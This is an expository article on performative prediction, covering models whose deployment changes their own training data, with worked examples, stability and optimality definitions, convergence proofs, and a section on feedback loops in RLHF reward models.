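# Performative prediction and performative reinforcement learning: models whose deployment changes their own training data

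## Models that change the data they are trained on

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies models whose use changes the outcomes they predict. In the standard example, a bank trains a model on past loans to estimate each applicant's risk of default, and it charges a high interest rate where the estimate is high. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk of default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy in *Performative Prediction* (2021), the paper that founded the field when it first came out in 2020.

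The bank may not notice this, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a group of applicants would default 10 per cent of the time at the ordinary interest rate, but the model wrongly predicts 20 per cent. The bank raises their rate, and 16 per cent of them default. Its records show a forecast of 20 per cent and an outcome of 16 per cent, which looks like a modest error. The records do not include the 10 per cent figure, because nobody in the group borrowed at the ordinary rate. When the bank fits its next model to these loans, it will treat 16 per cent as a fact about the applicants.

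A forecast can also make itself wrong. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, describe a crowd driving home from a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. A navigation service predicts that a small country road will be faster, many drivers take it, and it jams. Whether a forecast makes itself wrong or right depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, models "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most people to do, and "trackers", who do what they expect most people to do. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Sometimes an institution wants its forecast to be wrong. Some school districts in the United States predict which pupils are unlikely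 to graduate so that schools can help them, and every pupil who graduates as a result lowers the model's accuracy.

If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it, even if their tastes don't change. Perdomo and colleagues also list recommendations among the predictions that shape preferences, and through them consumption. A change in taste persists after the platform stops promoting the video, while the effect of exposure ends, and a record of clicks does not distinguish the two.

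### The distribution map

Supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known answers, ordinarily rests on risk minimization. Each example z = (x, y) pairs some features x, such as an applicant's income and payment history, with an outcome y, such as whether the applicant defaulted. A list of numbers θ, the model's parameters, determines its predictions. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on the example z; the squared gap between prediction and outcome is a common choice. If the examples come from a distribution D, the risk of θ is its average loss over D, and training looks for the parameters with the lowest risk:

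θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D.

D is unknown, so in practice the average loss on a sample replaces the expected loss over D. In the formula, D does not depend on θ, which means the applicants and their chances of repaying are the same whichever model the bank chooses. A similar assumption is safe for predicting eclipses but not for the bank's loans, and a low error on past loans is therefore weak evidence about the error on the loans the model will price.

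Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed D with a distribution map, D(θ): the rule that gives the distribution of data that appears once the model with parameters θ is deployed. The natural measure of a model is then its performative risk, the expected loss on the distribution that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Because θ now appears twice, changing the parameters can alter the risk by changing the predictions or by changing the data. "Best model" can therefore mean two different things, since a model can be the best fit to the data it produces without having the lowest performative risk of all models.

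A biased coin, adapted from an example in the same paper, illustrates the map. Let a feature X be either +1 or −1, and let the model predict heads with probability ½ + θX. Suppose that the actual probability of heads is ½ + 0.2X + 0.25θX, where 0.2X does not depend on the model and 0.25θX is the prediction's effect on the coin. At θ = 0, the model predicts 50 per cent whatever X is. When X = +1, heads comes up 70 per cent of the time, and the best fit to those data is θ = 0.2. Once deployed, the refitted model predicts 70 per cent, but heads now comes up 75 per cent of the time. Deploying the next fit, θ = 0.25, moves the frequency to 76.25 per cent. Each refit matches the data it was trained on, but deploying it changes how often heads comes up. Repeatedly fitting, deploying and collecting new data is called repeated risk minimization, or retraining. In this example the error shrinks each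 time, from 20 percentage points to 5 to 1.25, but the definition of D(θ) does not guarantee this.

Perdomo and colleagues interpret the map causally, with D(θ) as the distribution that results from an intervention setting the parameters to θ. A correlation between models and data is not enough to identify this distribution. If a bank happened to adopt a strict model just before a recession, its records would pair the strict model with high default rates, whereas the default rate under D(θ) is the one that adopting the strict model would produce with everything else unchanged.

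This definition is limited in two ways. First, it assumes the map is stateless, meaning that deploying the same model at two different times yields the same distribution, so borrowers' responses to the current model cannot depend on last year's model. Second, the lender generally does not know the map. It can only deploy a model and observe the resulting data, which are drawn from D at the deployed θ and, without further assumptions, give no information about D at any other θ.

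### Outside drift and gaming

Engineers who maintain deployed models see all this as distribution shift, meaning that the data no longer resemble the training set, and they commonly respond by retraining whatever the cause. Much of the shift they meet is not performative. For example, a recession raises defaults whichever model a bank uses. Research on concept drift covers changes of every origin, and Perdomo and colleagues remark that this generality has made it hard for researchers in that field to agree on a language and an objective. Performative prediction is narrower, and in its basic form it attributes all movement in the data to the deployed model. A shift is performative to the extent that the data would have looked different had the bank deployed another model. In a real recession, the bank's model will usually cause only part of the shift, and the basic theory does not account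 for the rest.

Gaming a score is only one form of performativity. Bank customers who learn what a credit model rewards may change their payment patterns to suit it, and Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys books because the number of books at home predicts a pupil's success. Strategic classification, the study of such behaviour, is a special case of performative prediction in which D(θ) describes how people adjust their features to a known rule. But the drivers on the country road and the borrower who defaults under a high rate manipulate nothing, so measures against gaming, such as keeping the formula secret, would not help them.

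The lender faces both problems, and they need different solutions. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts default *conditional on the interest rate* might account for the rate's effect. They consider customers who change their financial behaviour harder to handle, because the correlations the model learned from old records stop holding.

### Can a public forecast be correct?

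The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that does something when spoken. For example, saying "I apologize" is an apology. The problem of predictions changing what they predict is older than machine learning, and economists and sociologists argued over it for much of the twentieth century.

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the outcome (summarized in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). Merton (1948) named one form of this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, using a parable about a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. He observed that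 predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. A footnote describes the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the prediction fails.

Merton worried mainly about mistaken evidence, because the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right". *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) includes this mistake in its definition, which requires believers to misread the causal order and think their belief merely reflected the facts. Biggs also tests whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. Researchers have applied this test to teachers by convincing them that a few randomly chosen pupils have unusual potential, then comparing those pupils with their classmates at the end of the year. The researchers set the prediction and observe the outcome, so they measure two points on something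 very like a distribution map.

The formal reply to Morgenstern came in 1954 from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, from Herbert Simon. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which changes nothing because nobody hears it, from a public one. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the prediction p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A public prediction is correct if R(p) = p. If R is continuous, a correct prediction always exists, because R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1 and so must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. Simon studied elections, where voters may desert a candidate who leads in the polls. Suppose that publishing a forecast vote share of p leads to an actual share of 0.8 − 0.5p. A forecast of 60 per cent then produces 50 per cent, a forecast of 50 per cent produces 55 per cent, and a forecast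 of 53.3 per cent comes true.

This refutes the claim that correct public forecasts are impossible in principle, but it helps a working forecaster much less because, as Palacio-Vera points out, finding the right p requires knowing R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Continuity can also fail. Suppose a town vaccinates everyone whenever the published risk of an outbreak is at least 50 per cent, which cuts the risk to zero, and otherwise does nothing and faces a 90 per cent risk. Then no published number is correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

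*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that if the forecaster may randomize, an efficient algorithm can find forecasts that match outcomes on average across a chosen collection of tests. The algorithm needs no continuity assumption and no advance knowledge of how people respond. The paper also shows that these forecasts can be nearly useless, since they can pass every test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. I think the second result deserves as much weight as the first, because it shows that the agreement between forecast and outcome that earlier authors asked for is a weak requirement.

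Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how machine learning differs from the economists' setting. It makes separate predictions about individuals, each of which can affect the person it is about, rather than one central forecast about the whole economy. People's features can change as well as their outcomes. The model also comes from a limited family, so its predictions may be imperfect even when they are kept private.

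### Reward models and the people who judge

The same loop can arise in systems that learn to act. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, to maximize reward, a numerical score for its actions. A video platform's policy might choose the next video based on what the visitor has watched, with minutes watched as the reward. Because actions have later consequences, training maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, for a discount γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one.

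For a chatbot the prompt is the situation and the response is usually treated as a single action. What is missing is the score, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Developers therefore show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score that accounts for the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring response A to response B equal the difference of their scores:

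P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When the two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will choose each half the time. If A's score is one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88 per cent. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions. The model's loss on a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice, and training minimizes the average loss. This is ordinary risk minimization, with a prompt and two responses as the features and the human choice as the outcome.

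Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the chatbot's policy to produce responses that score well. An unrestricted policy tends to find odd responses that the reward model overrates, because no person ever judged anything like them. Developers hold it back with a penalty, so that it maximizes

E[r(response)] − κ · KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the chatbot before this stage. The KL weight κ sets the strength of the penalty. In iterated RLHF, the developer repeatedly collects comparisons of the latest model's outputs, refits the reward model and retrains the policy.

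*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) lists chatbots and AI assistants, along with credit scores and traffic estimates, as predictions that people react to. A reward model influences people indirectly, because users never see its scores, only the responses of a policy trained on them. That policy also generates the responses compared in the next round, so the features change even if every judge's preferences stay the same. The judges may also have spent months using an earlier version of the policy, and if that experience changed what they like, the outcomes change too.

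Reward models have a gap in their data like the lender's missing 10 per cent. Comparisons made by people who have grown used to an assistant don't show what those people would have preferred without it, yet a reward model can still fit the comparisons very well. The lender has one advantage, which is that whether a borrower defaulted is a matter of fact, even if the bank contributed to the default. A reward model's only target is human judgement. The feedback loop is probably strongest when the judges are users choosing between two drafts or pressing a thumbs-up button. Hiring raters weakens it only to the extent that the raters' preferences aren't shaped by the assistants they use outside work.

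## Performative stability and performative optimality

A lender choosing between models can judge each one on the data the lender's current model has produced, or on the data the model itself would produce if deployed. Perdomo and colleagues turned these two choices into two definitions of a good model. Both definitions use Risk(φ, D(θ)), the expected loss of the model with parameters φ on the distribution that appears once the lender deploys the model with parameters θ. The performative risk, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)), is a model's expected loss on the distribution that its own deployment produces.

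A model θ_PS is performatively stable if no other model fits the data from its own deployment better:

Risk(θ_PS, D(θ_PS)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(θ_PS)) for every φ.

A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

Risk(θ_PO, D(θ_PO)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(φ)) for every φ.

The two conditions differ only in the data used to evaluate the alternatives. A deployed model is stable if no alternative φ has lower risk on the data the deployed model produced, even though deploying φ would have produced different data. It is optimal if no alternative would have lower risk on the data that alternative would itself produce. A lender that refits to the data from a stable model gets the same model back, so stable models are the fixed points of retraining. The optimum never has a higher performative risk than a stable model, because the optimality condition includes the stable model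 among the alternatives. If the distribution map is constant, both conditions reduce to ordinary risk minimization.

### The biased coin, worked through

The biased coin example from the previous section is simple enough to solve completely. The model still assigns heads a probability of ½ + θX, where X is ±1. The actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX, with μ and the feedback strength ε replacing the earlier 0.2 and 0.25. Let Y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let the loss be the squared difference between Y and the predicted probability.

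To find Risk(φ, D(θ)), expand the square of (Y − ½) − φX. The term (Y − ½)² is ¼ whichever way the coin lands, and (φX)² is φ². For the cross term, Y − ½ averages (μ + εθ)X for a given X, and X² = 1, so the term averages −2φ(μ + εθ). Therefore

Risk(φ, D(θ)) = ¼ − 2φ(μ + εθ) + φ².

For a fixed θ, this is lowest at φ = μ + εθ, the model that retraining would produce after θ is deployed. Now set μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, which makes the feedback slightly weaker than before. A forecaster who fits a model to data gathered at θ = 0 and assumes the coin won't change chooses θ = μ = 0.2.

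The stable model has to be its own best refit, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. For the optimum, the forecaster sets φ equal to θ before minimizing. The performative risk is then

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

and its minimum is at θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2/0.6, or about 0.333.

| Model | θ | Predicted heads when X = +1 | Actual heads when X = +1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
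| Ignores feedback | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's probabilities are exactly right. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by almost seven percentage points but still has the lowest average loss, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

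The two models differ because θ affects the performative risk both through the model's fit to the data and through the data itself. At a stable model, a small change in θ barely affects the fit to the existing data, which is already the best possible. But the change also alters the data, and that usually does affect the loss. In the coin example, raising θ from 0.25 to 0.26 cuts the performative risk by about 0.001, almost entirely by changing the coin.

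*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that gaps between stability and optimality are the normal case for probability forecasts. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an expert with no influence on the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. For any such rule, the paper constructs a situation with exactly one self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is correct once the expert has made it, where a different forecast has a higher expected score. It also proves that if the way outcomes respond to forecasts is random and meets mild smoothness conditions, the probability that a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is also self-consistent is zero.

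### No stable model, or several

Some distribution maps have no stable model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1 and the loss is (y − θ)². The outcome y is always 0 if θ is at least ½, and always 1 if θ is below ½. When every outcome is 0, retraining gives θ = 0, which makes every outcome 1. Retraining then gives θ = 1, which makes every outcome 0 again. The model alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and the loss after each deployment is 1, the worst possible value. The optimum, θ = ½, has a loss of ¼.

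The cause is the jump at ½. Such jumps are common wherever an institution acts on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, which direct help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. The pupils' actual chance of graduating jumps at that level.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the forecaster randomize among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produced. Choosing between θ = 0 and θ = 1 with equal probability is not stable, because the loss is always 1, while a constant forecast of ½ would have had a loss of ¼ on the same outcomes. Retraining on the whole history instead of only the latest data, starting from 0 and collecting one outcome per round, gives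 the forecasts 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, 2/5, ½, 3/7 and so on. These converge to ½, and a mixture of all of them approaches stability. The limit is also optimal in this example, though a stable mixture need not be. The paper's main theorem extends the result to any distribution map, even a discontinuous one, provided the learning algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

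A single stable model exists under fairly weak conditions if the map has no jumps. Perdomo and colleagues rule them out with a condition called ε-sensitivity:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The coin example satisfies the condition with the same ε, since changing θ by one unit changes the chance of heads by ε. The cutoff example violates it for every ε, because an arbitrarily small change in θ that crosses ½ moves the outcome by a full unit.

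They prove that at least one performatively stable model exists if the map is ε-sensitive for some finite ε, however large, the loss is convex in the parameters and jointly continuous in the data and parameters, and the set of allowed parameters is convex and compact (closed and bounded). The proof considers the set of best refits to D(θ) for each θ. Continuity and compactness ensure that this set is never empty and that, as θ approaches a limit, any limit of best refits is a best refit for the limiting θ. Convexity ensures that the set contains every point between any two of its members. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a θ that belongs to its own set of best refits. With a single parameter and a unique best refit, this is the argument Grunberg and Modigliani used for public forecasts.

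A stable point may also fail to exist when the set of permitted estimates is unbounded. Suppose a publisher estimates a price as θ and buyers then always pay θ + 1. Under squared loss, each refit is one unit higher than the last, so no estimate is stable. If estimates are capped at 10, then 10 is stable, because the price is then 11 and no permitted estimate is closer to it.

The theorem does not guarantee that there is only one stable model. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability θ that a new payment app will catch on, and shops are more willing to accept the app if they expect it to succeed. Let the actual probability of success be σ(8(θ − ½)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. With squared loss, the best refit is the actual probability, so retraining replaces θ with σ(8(θ − ½)). This leaves θ unchanged at about 0.02, at 0.5 and at about 0.98, so there are three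 stable models.

The starting point determines which of these stable points retraining reaches. From 0.4 the forecasts go to 0.31, 0.18, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.02. From 0.6 they go to 0.69, 0.82, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.98. The app's prospects are the same in both runs, and only the first forecast differs. Near 0.5 each round roughly doubles the distance from 0.5, so retraining stays there only if it starts there. "Stable" therefore means only that refitting returns the same model, not that retraining recovers from a small disturbance. The model at 0.5 also has the highest performative risk of any available model, 0.25, compared with 0.021 at either of the outer stable points. The performative optima are forecasts of exactly 0 and exactly 1, which both have a risk of 0.018, and neither is stable.

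Oesterheld and colleagues give a similar example, in which a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the response curve in the paper, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all self-consistent. Under squared loss, the 10 and 90 per cent forecasts have the same expected loss, 0.09, so minimising expected loss does not favour the forecast under which the bank probably survives over the one under which it probably fails.

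### What one deployment can show

A lender can test a model for stability with data it already has. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest collecting data while the model is in use, finding the model that minimizes the loss on those data, and checking whether the deployed model does as well. With a finite sample, the lender can establish stability only to within a small margin of loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since nothing in the data collected at a stable point contradicts the model, though another model may have a lower loss if deployed.

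The same data cannot show whether the model is optimal. Suppose a forecaster has deployed θ = 0.25 on a biased coin and sees heads 75 per cent of the time when X = +1. This happens with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, with μ = 0.25 and no feedback, and with μ = 0.3 and ε = −0.2, where a prediction of heads makes heads less likely. The model is stable in all three cases, but the optimum is 0.333 in the first, 0.25 in the second and 0.214 in the third. If the forecaster knew that the feedback was linear, they could tell the three cases apart by deploying one more model. In general, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, stability is a property of a single model, but certifying an optimum requires comparing all models, each on the distribution it would induce.

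Trying a few similar models may not help either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the performative risk can be concave, shaped like a hill, even when the loss is strongly convex and the feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge. The coin illustrates this with the invented values μ = −0.1 and ε = 0.8, if the forecaster may only choose θ between 0 and ½. The performative risk is then ¼ + 0.2θ − 0.6θ². Retraining leads to θ = 0, which is stable and has a risk of 0.25. A forecaster who tries θ = 0.1 sees the risk rise to 0.264 and so has good reason to go back. The risk falls below 0.25 only when θ passes ⅓, and its minimum is 0.20 at θ = ½, the far end of the range.

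### Leader and follower

In what economists call a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move, knowing that a follower will see it and respond. The leader's best commitment, together with the response to it, is a Stackelberg equilibrium. In strategic classification, where applicants adjust their features to a known rule, the bank leads by publishing a classifier. Each applicant then picks the features that give the best result after subtracting the cost of changing them. Perdomo and colleagues observe that the bank's equilibrium classifier is exactly the performatively optimal one, since the bank has to judge each classifier by the applicants it would face after publishing it.

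Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, where each side's choice is the best reply to the other's. The bank treats the current population as given. A borrower who defaults under a high interest rate also counts as a follower, because the default comes after the bank's choice and depends on it.

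The leader's advantage depends on keeping to the commitment. In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, after the forecaster deploys the optimal θ = 0.333, heads comes up 76.7 per cent of the time when X = +1. On those data, a model with θ = 0.267 would have a loss of 0.1789, lower than the current model's 0.1833. If the forecaster switches, the coin's bias changes again and the loss rises to 0.1860. A team that retrains whenever a refit looks better on recent data will therefore move away from the optimum even after reaching it.

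Finding a stable or an optimal model can be computationally hard. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once the feedback is slightly stronger than the level at which retraining is sure to converge, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games. This holds even with a squared loss and a distribution that shifts linearly with the parameters. Finding the optimum was already known to be NP-hard in strategic classification, and Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding even a local optimum can be intractable. These are worst-case results for problems with many parameters, so a typical lender's problem may be easier.

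## When repeated retraining converges

In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, a forecaster who starts from θ = 0 and keeps retraining deploys 0.200, 0.240, 0.248, 0.2496 and so on, approaching the stable model at 0.25. In the example with a cutoff at ½, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges, as it does for the coin, whenever the data respond weakly enough to the model. How weak the response must be depends on both the loss and the population.

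### Sensitivity, smoothness and curvature

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move, in earth mover's distance (also called Wasserstein distance), per unit change in the model's parameters. Suppose a bank changes one parameter by 0.1, and in response 3 per cent of applicants each close one credit line while everyone else stays the same. The distribution has moved by 0.03 credit lines per applicant, or 0.3 per unit of the parameter. So ε is at least 0.3, and exactly 0.3 if no other pair of models gives a higher ratio.

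The other two numbers describe the loss. Its curvature m is a lower limit on how sharply it bends as the parameters change:

ℓ(z; φ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(φ − θ) + (m/2)‖φ − θ‖²,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes in each parameter. With one parameter, this means that the second derivative is never below m. A loss with m > 0 is strongly convex. Its smoothness L is an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes, both when the parameters move and when the example moves:

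‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z; θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ and ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖.

For the coin, the gradient of the squared loss is 2θ − 2X(Y − ½). Raising θ by 1 raises the gradient by 2, and changing tails to heads changes the gradient by 2, so m = L = 2.

A lender can calculate m and L because it chooses its loss, but it usually does not know the sensitivity, which is a property of the borrowers.

### The theorem and its proof

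If ε < m/L, repeated risk minimization converges from any starting model to a unique performatively stable model, and after t rounds

‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εL/m)^t ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖.

For the coin, εL/m is 0.2, and the distance from the stable model does shrink fivefold each round, from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0004. When εL/m is 0.5, cutting the initial distance a thousandfold takes at most ten rounds. At 0.9 it can take 66 rounds, or five and a half years for a lender that retrains monthly, and at 0.99 it can take 688.

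The proof compares two deployed models, θ and θ′. Let A be the best refit to D(θ) and B the best refit to D(θ′). The goal is to show that A and B are closer together than θ and θ′.

Let g be the gradient of the average loss on D(θ), and g′ the gradient of the average loss on D(θ′), both evaluated at B. Since A has the lowest average loss on D(θ), that loss rises along the line from A to B, and curvature makes the slope increase by at least m per unit of distance. At B, therefore,

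(B − A)·g ≥ m‖B − A‖².

On D(θ′), B is the best model, so moving from B towards A cannot reduce the loss. This gives (B − A)·g′ ≤ 0. Subtracting the second inequality from the first,

m‖B − A‖² ≤ (B − A)·(g − g′) ≤ ‖B − A‖ ‖g − g′‖.

The gradients g and g′ belong to the same model and differ only because the data differ. Turning D(θ) into D(θ′) moves the examples by an average distance of at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, and moving an example by one unit changes its gradient by at most L. So ‖g − g′‖ ≤ εL‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by m‖B − A‖ gives

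‖B − A‖ ≤ (εL/m)‖θ − θ′‖.

If εL/m is below one, retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εL/m. Banach's contraction theorem then completes the proof. Successive retraining steps shrink geometrically, so their total length is finite and the models approach a limit, which retraining leaves unchanged. Only one model can be left unchanged, because retraining brings any two different models closer together. Taking θ′ = θ_PS in the last inequality gives the convergence rate.

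This theorem adds uniqueness to the existence result for convex losses and bounded parameters, which holds for any finite ε. The payment app whose success depends on its forecast has ε = 2 and m = L, well outside the theorem's condition, and it has three stable models. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the same contraction holds when distances between models are not Euclidean, provided that ε, L and m all use the matching measure.

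### Why each assumption is needed

Perdomo and colleagues also construct problems in which retraining fails because a single assumption is missing. The simplest has a loss with no curvature. Let the loss be yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y be 0.01θ. After the forecaster deploys θ = 0.5, the outcome is 0.005. An alternative model φ has a loss of 0.005φ, which is lowest at φ = −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome −0.01, so the best refit is 1. Deploying 1 makes the outcome 0.01, so the best refit is −1 again. Retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, although θ = 0 is stable. Making the feedback a million times weaker would not help, because a straight line with any slope is lowest at one end of the range.

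Strong convexity can determine whether repeated retraining converges, whereas in ordinary supervised learning it mostly makes training faster. A forecaster can add curvature with a penalty of (m/2)θ², which changes the refit to −0.01θ/m, as long as that lies between −1 and 1. With m = 0.02, the successive models are 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on, approaching 0. With m = 0.005, they are 0.5, −1, 1, −1 and so on, because the penalty is too weak to offset the feedback.

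The penalty also changes which model is stable. Adding θ² to the coin's loss halves the refit to (0.2 + 0.2θ)/2, so the distance to the stable model shrinks tenfold each round instead of fivefold. But the stable model is now θ = 0.111, which predicts heads 61 per cent of the time when X = +1, while heads actually comes up 72 per cent of the time. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that strong regularization (a large penalty of this kind) can eliminate the meaningful stable points.

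Curvature without smoothness doesn't guarantee convergence either. Let the loss of a model φ on an outcome y be 40·max(−1, yφ) + ½(φ − 1)², and suppose that deploying θ makes the outcome y = 0.1θ. If the forecaster deploys θ = 2, the outcome is 0.2, and the first term falls as φ decreases to −5, then stays flat. The second term is lowest at φ = 1, but the first is steep enough to make −5 the best refit. Deploying −5 makes the outcome −0.5. The first term is now flat from φ = 2 upwards, and the best refit is 2, so retraining alternates between 2 and −5. The same construction works for weaker feedback, though the factor of 40 has to grow as ε shrinks.

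In the last counterexample, the loss is well behaved but the feedback is too strong. A publisher chooses a price estimate θ to minimize squared loss, for which m = L, and buyers then pay 1 + εθ. With ε = 1, this is the earlier example with no stable estimate. With ε = 1.1, the stable estimate is −10, but a publisher who starts at 0 deploys 1, then 2.1, then 3.31, moving farther from −10 each time.

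These examples rule out a weaker general condition on ε, L and m, but a particular problem can violate the condition and still converge. Suppose an outcome is always twice some feature plus random noise, and people change that feature a great deal whenever the model changes. The sensitivity ε may be very large, but every refit gives a slope of 2, so retraining converges after one round. The condition can fail here because ε measures all movement in the data, including movement that does not change the best fit.

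### Small steps and limited data

A company with a large model may not refit it from scratch each time. In repeated gradient descent, it deploys a model, collects data, takes one step down the gradient and deploys the result:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η E[∇ℓ(z; θ_t)], with z drawn from D(θ_t),

where η is the step size. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to the unique stable model if η ≤ 2/(L + m) and ε < m/((L + m)(1 + 1.5ηL)). For the coin, the limit on ε approaches ½ as the steps get smaller, compared with 1 for full retraining. They left open whether single steps really tolerate less feedback.

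Gradient steps converge under the same limit on ε as full retraining, provided they are small enough not to overshoot. Between two models a distance r apart, curvature makes the expected gradients differ by at least mr along the line joining them, and the shift in the data can offset at most εLr of that. If ε < m/L, some difference remains, so a small enough step from each model brings the two closer.

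Smaller steps need more deployments. In the coin example with η = 0.1, each step leaves 84 per cent of the distance to the stable model, so reducing that distance a thousandfold takes 40 deployments, against five with full refits. A company can also take several gradient steps on the same data before releasing a new model. Researchers call this lazy deployment, and they call releasing after every step greedy deployment.

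The theorem also assumes that each refit uses the whole distribution. With samples, Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining reaches a distance δ from the stable model and stays within it, with high probability, if ε < m/(2L) and the number of examples in round t is on the order of

(1/(εδ))^d · log(t/p).

Here d is the number of dimensions in each example and p is the allowed probability of failure. Extreme examples must also be rare. With this many examples, the sampling error is no larger than the shift the theorem already allows, as long as the model is more than δ away from the stable point. Together they can be twice the original shift, so the condition has a factor of 2.

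Halving δ multiplies the required number of examples by 2^d, which is 4 if d = 2 but 2,048 for a loan record with ten features and one outcome (d = 11). A lender probably needs fewer examples than this, because the refit depends only on average gradients, while the calculation requires the whole sample to match the whole distribution in earth mover's distance, which is very hard in many dimensions. The required number also grows as ε approaches zero, even though the problem then becomes ordinary supervised learning.

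*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) bounds the excess risk after T rounds of retraining when at most k of the n people in the sample respond to predictions. Excess risk is the gap in average loss between the retrained model and the best available one on the original population. Two of the bound's three terms are sampling errors that shrink as n grows. The third depends on the share k/n, so collecting more data does not reduce it if the same proportion of people keeps reacting. This third term also contains a sum of powers of ε(1 + c), where c is a constant from the paper's assumptions. If ε(1 + c) is below one, the sum stays bounded however many times the lender retrains. Otherwise, it can grow without limit.

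*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the convergence condition for a similar reason. If at least a fraction α of the data does not respond to the model, the contraction factor falls from εL/m to (1 − α)εL/m. If half the data is unresponsive, the condition allows twice the sensitivity. However, outside changes in the unresponsive half can move the stable model between rounds.

### A simulated lender

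Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining by simulating a bank with real credit records from Kaggle. The data covered 18,357 applicants, 45 per cent of whom had defaulted, with ten features each. Applicants could change three features: the share of their available credit in use, the number of open credit lines, and the number of real estate loans. The bank fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability of default.

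Each simulated applicant chose new features x′ to minimize the weighted sum θ·x′ plus a penalty of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε) for moving away from the original features x. Setting the derivative to zero gives x′ = x − εθ for the adjustable features. Two models θ and θ′ therefore move the same applicant to points at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, so ε is also the sensitivity of the distribution map. A larger ε lowers the penalty for a given change. Changing features did not affect whether an applicant defaulted.

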